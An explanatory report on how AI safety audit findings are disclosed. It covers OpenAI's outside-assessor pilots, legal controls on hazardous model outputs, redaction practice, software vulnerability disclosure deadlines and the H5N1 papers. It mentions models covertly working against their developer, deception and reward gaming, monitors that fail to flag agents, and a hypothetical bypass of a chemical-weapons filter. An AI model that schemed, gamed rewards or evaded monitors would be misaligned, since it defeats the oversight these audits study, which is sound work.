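The pilots OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 keep more of the sensitive material with the developer. Their protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods, which typically restrict assessors from moving to a competitor for some time. The four assessors will work with different material, according to the plans Mowshowitz quotes and Transluce's own announcement.

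| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, in order to monitor and debug training | The internals of models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | Samples of the model from different stages of training, records of its behaviour, monitoring records |
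| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, including at least one internal-only model; past transcripts; safety documents |

Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, using devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. Apollo Research has announced that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months.

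These controls also limit what the assessors can find. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

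Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

Some of these restrictions plausibly serve security, since a broad search of internal messages could expose many secrets that no assessor needs. But the rule about unapproved employees protects OpenAI more than it protects the public. An engineer who wants to tell Apollo about a weak safeguard isn't spreading dangerous instructions, and having to involve the company may discourage them from speaking. OpenAI could instead let assessors hear from any employee and protect security by restricting what the assessors may write down or publish.

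### Material the law already restricts

Some outputs are subject to legal controls regardless of the contract. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Data the government has declassified or removed from the category are exempt.

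The definition does not depend on who created the data, and nothing in it excludes the output of an AI model. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the government considers it classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. It is uncertain whether courts would enforce this against a private auditor. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional.

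The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do either. An honest auditor is unlikely to intend harm, but it could still get into legal trouble by sending a transcript to colleagues who might pass it on.

An auditor without a security clearance may not know whether a model's statement about weapon design is correct, and officials who do know are generally not free to confirm it. Emailing the passage to an expert would spread it further. It is therefore sensible to agree on a contact at the US Department of Energy before testing a model on nuclear weapons. If a suspicious output appears, the auditor should stop the session, lock the device and list who has seen the text. It should not copy, quote or summarise the text. It can then tell the contact that it may have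 a problem, without describing the content, and wait for instructions on how to hand over or destroy the material. It would be safer for the government to run such tests itself, using cleared staff and secure computers.

Export controls are more likely to affect an ordinary audit. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data, including information needed to design, produce, operate or repair military items. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology for items with both civilian and military uses. Under both, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, although permanent residents are exempt. An auditor could break the rules by sharing a folder with its own team or storing files on a server abroad.

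Unlike Restricted Data, information that is already lawfully public generally falls outside these export rules. A model's output is probably not controlled if it repeats a textbook, but it may be if it contains a new design for a missile part. Until a specialist decides whether the output is controlled, the auditor should limit the file to people who may lawfully see it. To share it with anyone else, the auditor may need a licence from the State Department or the Commerce Department. Both departments' rules exempt some transfers of data that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, which is another reason to encrypt audit files.

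In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. Carrying out a properly documented audit is presumably a reasonable excuse. A tester who forgot to delete a transcript from a personal laptop, and still had it a year after the project ended, would have a weaker one.

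### Three audiences

An auditor has to decide how much detail each reader of its report needs. The Canadian guidance sets a default of maximum transparency but distinguishes three audiences. The public receives enough to understand the result, with as little as possible that would help someone misuse a model. Trusted actors, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may receive more sensitive information under appropriate controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve the model. Biologists use a similar form of tiered access.

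Suppose an auditor finds a way of asking questions that gets past a model's chemical-weapons filter. The developer needs the exact prompts, the answers and the model's settings to reproduce the failure. A government testing institute may also need the method, to check the finding and try it on other models. The public could be told that the filter failed, how often, and roughly what kind of tester made it fail.

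ISED advises considering carefully what readers could infer, then withholding from the public any feature of the measures, procedure or test set that could help malicious actors. Deleting the prompts may not be enough, because a report that describes the filter, the number of attempts and the testers' skills might let an expert guess the method. The guidance also asks for the model's version, settings and prompts so that others can replicate a test, but for a test of safeguards, those details may have to stay private.

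Test questions can contain dangerous details even if the model answers them badly. ISED recommends that the auditor withhold these questions and instead publish how it created and validated them, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. The metadata might include the number of questions, their broad subjects, the qualifications of the people who wrote them and the scores of human experts. A synthetic example is an invented question in the same style without the dangerous content.

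A synthetic example shows readers the test's format, such as whether the model had to choose from a list or write a full answer, but they still have to trust the auditor that the real questions are equally hard. A trusted actor could reduce this reliance by comparing the example with the real questions and stating publicly whether it is representative. The guidance already allows vetted recipients with a legitimate need to see the real questions, so only the comparison and public statement would be new.

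ISED also recommends holding back a large share of test questions to stop developers from training new models on them. Those questions may be harmless, so a reader can't conclude that missing questions were dangerous.

The guidance has no procedure for vetting trusted actors and no rule for who decides when the auditor and the developer disagree about which audience should receive a detail. It is most useful as a reason to prepare three versions of a finding from the start, since an auditor that cuts down one full report is more likely to leave in a dangerous detail by mistake.

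### Four levels of public disclosure

Public disclosure can itself be more or less complete. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels for embedded assessments:

- no information about the review;
- a statement that the review took place;
- a summary report;
- a detailed report.

If the public hears nothing, nobody outside can ask about the results. A bare statement that a review took place may be worse in one respect, because it can reassure people without telling them what the auditor found. A summary can give the main conclusions but leaves readers little evidence to check them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with supporting evidence, limitations and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

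These levels measure how much readers learn about the review, not how much dangerous information they receive. A detailed report can explain how an auditor tested a monitor, how many attacks the monitor missed and what the developer did next without describing a usable attack. Even a one-line summary can be hazardous if rivals can work out where to look just from knowing that a discovery was made. For most audits, auditors can probably write a long, informative report that omits the dangerous details.

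If the developer can see the results before the parties choose how detailed the report will be, it will prefer a detailed report after good news and a bare statement after bad news. Readers who understand this will treat every bare statement as a bad sign, including those that an auditor kept short for genuine security reasons. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on the level of detail before the results are known, and they can still remove specific passages if something dangerous turns up.

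Delaying publication can also protect details. OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors would give developers time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). For a weakness in a safeguard, a delay can be better than a permanent redaction, because the details become less dangerous once the developer has repaired the weakness. A delay does little for a weapon recipe, which remains just as dangerous after the model stops producing it.

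### Redactions that look alike

Readers of a published report cannot tell from a redaction alone what kind of information it hides. If a report says "The monitor did not flag agents that [redacted]," the missing words could describe a technique that would help an attacker, details of the monitor's design that a competitor would like to know, or an embarrassing mistake that is neither dangerous nor commercially valuable.

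Some passages are both dangerous and commercially sensitive. A precise description of a monitor's blind spot, for example, may help both an attacker and a rival company. The developer has a real safety reason to ask for its removal, but also benefits commercially, and even the auditor may find it hard to tell which motive led to the request.

Developers have described the permitted grounds for redaction broadly. Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal would protect an evaluator's main conclusions, but it leaves open how much of the supporting evidence a company could remove. OpenAI has the right to ask Transluce to redact "non-public information", which could cover almost anything an assessor learns on site.

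One possible remedy is to ban redacting findings just because they are unfavourable. To prevent such redactions, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrowly defined right to redact and that the evaluator keep editorial control. Apollo's terms contain a similar rule. In the monitor example, the ban would stop OpenAI from deleting the whole sentence because it looks bad. OpenAI could still delete the second half as confidential, which would leave the sentence too vague for readers to judge how serious the failure was.

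A materiality statement can tell readers how much such a redaction matters. METR's statements, and the one Transluce may make, address whether redactions matter to the auditor's own conclusions.

An auditor that has seen the full evidence can truthfully say that redactions did not change its conclusions, even if they removed every fact readers would need to check those conclusions. Apollo's terms address this problem better than the others. According to the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and "readers' ability to assess them". A useful statement would cover each effect separately.

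Even a good materiality statement may not explain why the developer removed something, so the auditor could label each gap as a hazard, trade secret, personal information or legal restriction. Similarly, the US Freedom of Information Act generally requires agencies to show how much they deleted from a record and which exemption they relied on, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. The auditor should assign the label, because a developer might describe a trade secret as a danger to the public.

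Labelling a redaction can itself cause harm. If a gap in the sentence about the monitor were marked "hazard", an attacker could infer that the missing technique probably works. The Freedom of Information Act makes an exception to labelling where the label would damage the interest that the redaction protects. Auditors could do the same by covering hazardous redactions in one general note at the end of the report, which would say that the report omits details of several safeguard weaknesses for security reasons, without showing where. Readers would still learn roughly how many redactions concerned safety and how many were commercial.

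The Safety and Security Committee could check the auditor's judgement, because it will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. By comparing them with the redacted version, it could discover that OpenAI had removed something important for a poor reason. But the committee is part of OpenAI's foundation, so its silence would do little to reassure a sceptical reader. A government institute or a second auditor with no stake in either organisation could read both versions and publish a short statement on whether the labels are accurate. This would give the dangerous details to one more organisation, so it is probably worth doing only when the redactions affect a major conclusion.

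Redaction labels also don't reveal any document that OpenAI never shows an assessor. There is nothing to redact, so the published report looks complete. Transluce's list of declined requests should reveal some of these omissions, as should Apollo's right to describe questions it could not assess.

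## How does software vulnerability disclosure work?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the program's owner never allowed, such as reading private files. The person who discovers one (the finder) usually can't repair it, because only the company or volunteer project that maintains the software (the vendor) can issue a corrected version. Until it does, anyone who learns the details can attack the software's users. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder normally needs no permission to publish once a fix is released or the deadline for one passes. This is the main difference from the contracts that bind many AI auditors.

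### From private report to publication

The finder first sends the vendor a private report, usually through a dedicated email address or web form. The report lists the affected versions, explains how to reproduce the flaw and often includes a proof of concept, a short piece of code that demonstrates the problem. The vendor acknowledges the report and begins triage, in which its engineers reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check whether other products contain the same faulty code. They then develop and test a fix, or a temporary measure such as switching off the vulnerable feature.

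The vendor and the finder agree on a date. On that day the vendor releases the fix with a public advisory, and the finder may publish an account of the discovery. Most flaws disclosed this way receive a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can use the same name for each flaw.

Users are still exposed until they install the fix, and they may have to wait for it. For example, if a phone uses a chip company's driver, the chip company may have a fix that the phone maker has not yet built into an update. Willis (2025) described this as an "upstream patch gap" when announcing a policy change at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team.

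Two voluntary international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a vendor receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 describes how the vendor handles a report internally, from verifying it to releasing a fix. Neither sets a date after which the finder may publish.

A finder who gets no answer from a vendor can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which sells no software and so has little stake in hiding or exaggerating a flaw. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. If it takes the case, it tries to contact the vendor and plans to publish a notice 45 days after its first attempt, so the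 vendor can't gain time by ignoring the center's email.

A coordinator is most useful when many vendors share a flaw, since one finder could hardly locate and brief them all. But each additional recipient could leak the details. Google Project Zero (2019) by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, including organisations the flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing cause leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

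### The dispute over who sets the date

People who found a software flaw once told the vendor and waited however long the fix took. According to Ozment (2005), frustration with slow vendors in the 1990s led to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where finders posted the details of flaws. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that users could protect themselves only if they knew about a flaw, and that only publicity made vendors hurry. Vendors replied that publishing before a fix helped attackers, so the vendor should choose the disclosure date.

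In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise, announcing on Bugtraq that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Neither side was entirely happy. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told GovTech that waiting 45 days "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need that long. He also conceded that CERT/CC would be criticised whatever it did.

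In 2002 two researchers, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal, submitted a draft of a common disclosure process to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but the task force did not adopt it. The ISO standards, published in 2013 and 2014, set out how a competent vendor handles a report but left the dispute over deadlines to the finders.

For over a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors set the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. (Google's team uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for this older practice, but most people now also use it for disclosure with a deadline.) Project Zero concluded that these delays were dangerous because attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws.

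### How long vendors get

Finders choose their own disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline from 2000. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, allows 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter limits for reports sent from January 2027 onward.

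| Finder or coordinator | Deadline if no fix appears | Extra time | If attackers already use the flaw | Wait between fix and full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable | May publish earlier | No fixed period |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days if a fix is imminent | 7 days | 30 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | None | 7 days | None, since it treats a published fix as disclosure |
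| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | Usually 30 days |

Project Zero has changed its rules several times. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period, after cases such as a vendor whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even if the fix came sooner, and in 2021 it moved to the current "90+30" rule. If the vendor ships a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to update. A fix on day 20 therefore means publication on day 50, and a fix on day 80 means publication on day 110. If the vendor uses the grace period and ships on day 100, Project Zero publishes by day 120. If the vendor misses the deadline without a grace period, Project Zero publishes on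 day 90.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical detail. Willis hoped that phone makers and others who depend on the vendor's code would see it and start asking for the fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero listed several reports sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

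Willis argued that the announcement would not help attackers, because all complex software has flaws and attackers learn little from hearing that one more exists. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings, partly because Google is not a neutral finder. It competes with some of the vendors it names and may gain when customers lose confidence in them. Applying the same rule to every vendor, including Google, partly protects against this conflict of interest.

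Even strict finders sometimes extend their deadlines. As of its 2025 update, Project Zero had done so in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor design flaws that Project Zero waited 216 days to disclose. Anthropic and CERT/CC also allow more time when a fix requires changing a technical standard, because many independent companies then have to act together.

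### What happens when a vendor stalls

A deadline shifts the consequences of delay onto the vendor. When the finder states a publication date in the first message, the vendor knows from the start that the report will be published then even if it does nothing. Without a deadline, if the vendor acknowledges the report and then stops answering, the finder has to decide alone when to publish, and the vendor can call any date irresponsible.

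Vendors could also try to avoid fixing a flaw by denying that it matters. If a vendor refuses to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that a bug the vendor considers harmless needs no secrecy. This gives vendors a reason to consider a report carefully before dismissing it.

A finder can sign away the freedom to publish. Some companies invite reports through programmes whose terms include a non-disclosure agreement, and CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications before reporting. VulnCheck refuses to take part in programmes that prohibit publication. An auditor under OpenAI's published 2025 clauses would face a similar restriction.

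Reasonable evidence suggests that publication speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The timing of publication was not random, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the flaws. It also measures the effect of actual publication, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication.

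Project Zero reports that by July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it had disclosed to them before the deadline. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There is no comparison group for these figures, and vendors might have improved anyway as security became more important to their customers.

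Judging roughly from these figures, most of vendors' apparent improvement at meeting the deadline comes from the grace period. Project Zero published 35 of the 204 flaws from before the grace period (17%) without a fix, but only 60 of the 1,927 since then (3%). Vendors fixed another 238 of the later flaws during the 14 extra days, so about 15% would have been late under a strict 90-day rule, which is close to the earlier rate. This doesn't show that the deadline failed, since some vendors probably planned around the extra days, and a fix in 104 days is much better than one in six months or none.

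### Protecting the finder

Searching for a flaw can look a lot like an attack. A finder who probes a company's website may break anti-hacking laws, and one who takes apart a program to study it may breach its licence or copyright law. In a typical safe harbour, the company lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use, and promises not to sue over such testing. It often also states that it considers the testing authorised, which helps because anti-hacking laws generally punish unauthorised access.

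A company can't make promises on behalf of prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test touches. In May 2022, the US Justice Department partly addressed this by directing prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy does not bind private companies, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also defines good-faith research as work whose purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or explains how to make a weapon may not fit that definition.

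*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers make two commitments to independent testers: the legal promise familiar from software, and a technical safe harbour that would protect testers from account suspension. A tester who sends many harmful requests looks like a malicious user, and a suspension can end a project even without a lawsuit. The paper also suggests that developers let independent reviewers, such as universities, vouch for testers in advance, and that they let suspended testers appeal.

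In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on the trustworthiness of AI systems from the law against breaking digital locks. The Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. That makes developers' voluntary promises more important, although such promises can't waive the criminal laws on holding or exporting dangerous information.

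### Reports to the state

Coordinated disclosure developed as an arrangement between private parties, and the role of governments was mostly to fund coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some laws now require vendors to tell a government about a flaw before the public learns of it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team may delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries if sharing it would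 itself create a risk.

The duty falls on the manufacturer and begins only once someone is exploiting the flaw, so a finder's private report of an unexploited flaw does not trigger it. While the law was under negotiation in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract spies and thieves, and that governments might use the flaws themselves. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws reduces the danger from theft, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw. But the state still learns about some flaws that most users can't yet defend against.

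Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a vendor must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. Finders generally may not publish details before a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor. A Chinese finder can therefore report a flaw to an American software company but can't ask CERT/CC to coordinate the response.

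The rules soon affected a well-known case. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component that records events in a vast number of programs, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. This followed the customs of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

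Critics of the Chinese rules worry that the ministry's reports reach the intelligence services, which could exploit a flaw before its vendor fixes it. In *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how the ministry's database shares reports with bodies including one run by the Ministry of State Security. This sharing makes misuse possible, but it is hard for outsiders to show that a particular attack began with a mandatory report.

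### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The right length for an embargo depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime. Keeping quiet until the fix is ready might be safest if nobody else would ever find the flaw, but if attackers are likely to find it next week, silence mainly keeps users from protecting themselves.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, examined more than 200 vulnerabilities with working attacks. Private researchers had collected them between 2002 and 2016, while the vendors did not know about them. After one year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile. The average vulnerability lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

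If a fraction *r* of flaws is rediscovered each year and the chance is the same every day, the probability that a flaw is rediscovered within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365). At RAND's rate, the probability of rediscovery within a 90-day deadline is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or about 1.4%. The other two rates below are hypothetical.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
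|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 16% |

At RAND's rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk of rediscovery by about one percentage point, which is a poor reason to rush a vendor. If the rate were 50% a year, the same cut would lower the risk by about ten points. Attackers would make only some of these rediscoveries, since other well-meaning finders are looking too.

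The assumption that a flaw has a constant daily chance of discovery is only an approximation. It implies that outsiders would find 56% of flaws over 14 years, but RAND's figure for that period was about 40%, according to CyberScoop. Some flaws are probably much easier to find than others, so the easy ones are found early and the hard ones can stay undiscovered for decades.

A second study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found higher rates. It estimated that finders independently rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. These figures suggest that someone else found at least 6% of the Chrome flaws within a month, over ten times what the constant-rate calculation gives for RAND's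 data.

The difference probably comes from the samples. RAND studied flaws held by people who wanted to keep them secret and had reason to prefer obscure ones. Chrome and Android attract many researchers hoping for rewards, and people using similar tools on the same code tend to find similar flaws. Estimating how long a flaw will stay secret therefore requires considering who else is searching the same code, and how.

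### What AI changed in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of searchers looking for software vulnerabilities. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, about twice its 2025 total of 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI.

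Attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries on some measures. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which still means about twice as many exploited flaws because the total doubled. Cisco's security researchers found a smaller rise. Published flaws were up 105% on the year before, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws were up 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, The Record). All three groups found more exploitation, though they define it differently.

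In response, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, replaced a 90-day limit with the 30 and 45 days in the table of deadlines. The company also cut the time it waits for an answer before turning to an outside coordinator from 30 days to 15. It argued that the old norms assumed people wrote fixes at human speed and two finders rarely found the same bug, and that neither assumption now holds. It reported seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gave no rate, so the table still uses RAND's 5.7%.

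Anthropic's public ledger of flaws doesn't supply that rate because it doesn't list rediscoveries separately. Flaws that were already known fall under "withdrawn", a category of 419 entries that also includes retractions and edited records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a duplicate is an entry that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings.

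The ledger is better evidence of how far repairs have fallen behind. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, who had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629. VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger. The lower figure probably reflects a delay in updating individual entries, since a flaw's details stay hidden until its disclosure window closes.

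Even by Anthropic's figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. That share should rise, since more than half of the reports in the ledger were recent, having appeared there since early September. But Anthropic, which was about to impose a 30-day limit, had not consistently enforced its old 90-day one. Some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed that deadline without a fix or publication, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

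Maintainers are short of time partly because they have to deal with false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Some maintainers ask for every finding, so Anthropic sends them reports that no human has reviewed and exempts these from the new deadlines. It also suggests patches and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

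The backlog weakens an old argument for deadlines. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little to help attackers, because its reports usually cover one part of a longer attack and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws. It was considering only a handful of unfixed cases, and it assumed that turning a report into an attack takes a lot of work. If Anthropic strictly applied its new limits to a backlog like November's, it could publish hundreds of unfixed flaws while AI is making attacks easier to build.

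Publishing a fix has also become riskier. Attackers have long compared the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch repaired, and Google's analysts think attackers may now be automating this with AI. The analysts attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to flaws that vendors had already patched and disclosed. Shorter vendor deadlines don't help with those flaws, and users need to install updates faster.

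A leak before the fix would probably do more damage than it used to. Suppose news of a critical flaw in a widely used programming language leaks a few days before the maintainers can release a fix. Website operators could only restrict access to their sites or wait, while attackers used AI models to search the code. Project Zero's early announcements are based on the judgement that knowing a flaw exists is of little use to an attacker. That judgement becomes harder to defend if an AI model, given only a product's name, can search the product for the flaw in a few days.

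## How does biosafety review treat results that may be too dangerous to publish?

Software disclosure deadlines depend on a vendor that can repair the flaw, but biological hazards rarely have a comparable fix. If a laboratory works out how to make a virus spread more easily, the method stays dangerous until people have immunity or a treatment, which can take years. Biosafety policy has therefore focused on which experiments should be done. Biologists have much less experience withholding finished results, and most of it comes from a few well-known cases.

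### Who reviews what, and when

In the United States, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads an experiment, is the first to judge whether it could be misused. A committee at the scientist's university or institute, called the institutional review entity, checks that judgement and weighs the risks against the benefits. The funder, often the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then decides whether to pay for the work and on what conditions. A journal usually sees the results only when the work is finished, perhaps years later, and decides whether to publish them.

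The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts created in 2004, has no fixed place in this sequence. The government can ask it for advice on general policy or, rarely, on a single paper, but the advice is not binding. In 2005 the board supported publishing a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

Classification is the government's main tool for keeping research results secret. Under a 1985 presidential directive, it is the proper way to restrict federally funded basic research, and unclassified results should stay unrestricted as far as the law allows. The directive left no established category for results that vetted scientists may read but the public may not.

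### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. That year, two teams with NIH funding altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September, so other scientists knew the virus could be altered this way before anyone considered restricting the papers.

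The government asked NSABB to review both manuscripts and announced the board's advice on 20 December 2011. The board recommended that the papers report their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked the authors to explain more fully why the work mattered for public health and how they had kept it safe.

Both journals were willing to consider leaving parts out, but they wanted scientists with a legitimate need to have access to them. *Science* made its cooperation depend heavily on a written, transparent government plan for sharing the missing parts. Officials started work on one but ran into several problems.

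- Someone had to decide who qualified. Many of the laboratories that most needed the details were in Asian and Middle Eastern countries where the virus was circulating, and their governments had little reason to accept an American agency as the judge.
- Details that the authors deliberately withheld could lose the export exemption for openly published research, so sending them abroad might require a licence.
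- A US agency that held the full manuscripts could receive a request for them under the Freedom of Information Act, and it was unclear whether it could refuse if the papers were unclassified.
- Hundreds of people might qualify, and with that many readers a leak seemed likely.

Withholding the results from countries that supply virus samples could also have put that supply at risk. These countries share samples from their outbreaks with the rest of the world, and in 2011 they had just negotiated an agreement on what they would get in return. Fouchier's team had worked with a strain from Indonesia, which had earlier stopped sharing samples because it thought the exchange was unfair.

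In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers or public-health officials. They agreed that publishing both papers in full after a delay was better than publishing shortened versions soon, partly because they saw no practical way to set up a sharing system quickly.

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised manuscripts, heard from both scientists and received a closed briefing. It then voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarification. The health department accepted this advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier needed a Dutch government export licence to send his final version abroad, and *Science* published it in June.

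The board gave two main reasons for the change. It thought the revised papers did not contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and it had seen new evidence that the details could help countries watch for worrying changes in wild viruses. The revised text also made clear that Fouchier's ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air, which corrected an alarming impression from the earlier discussion.

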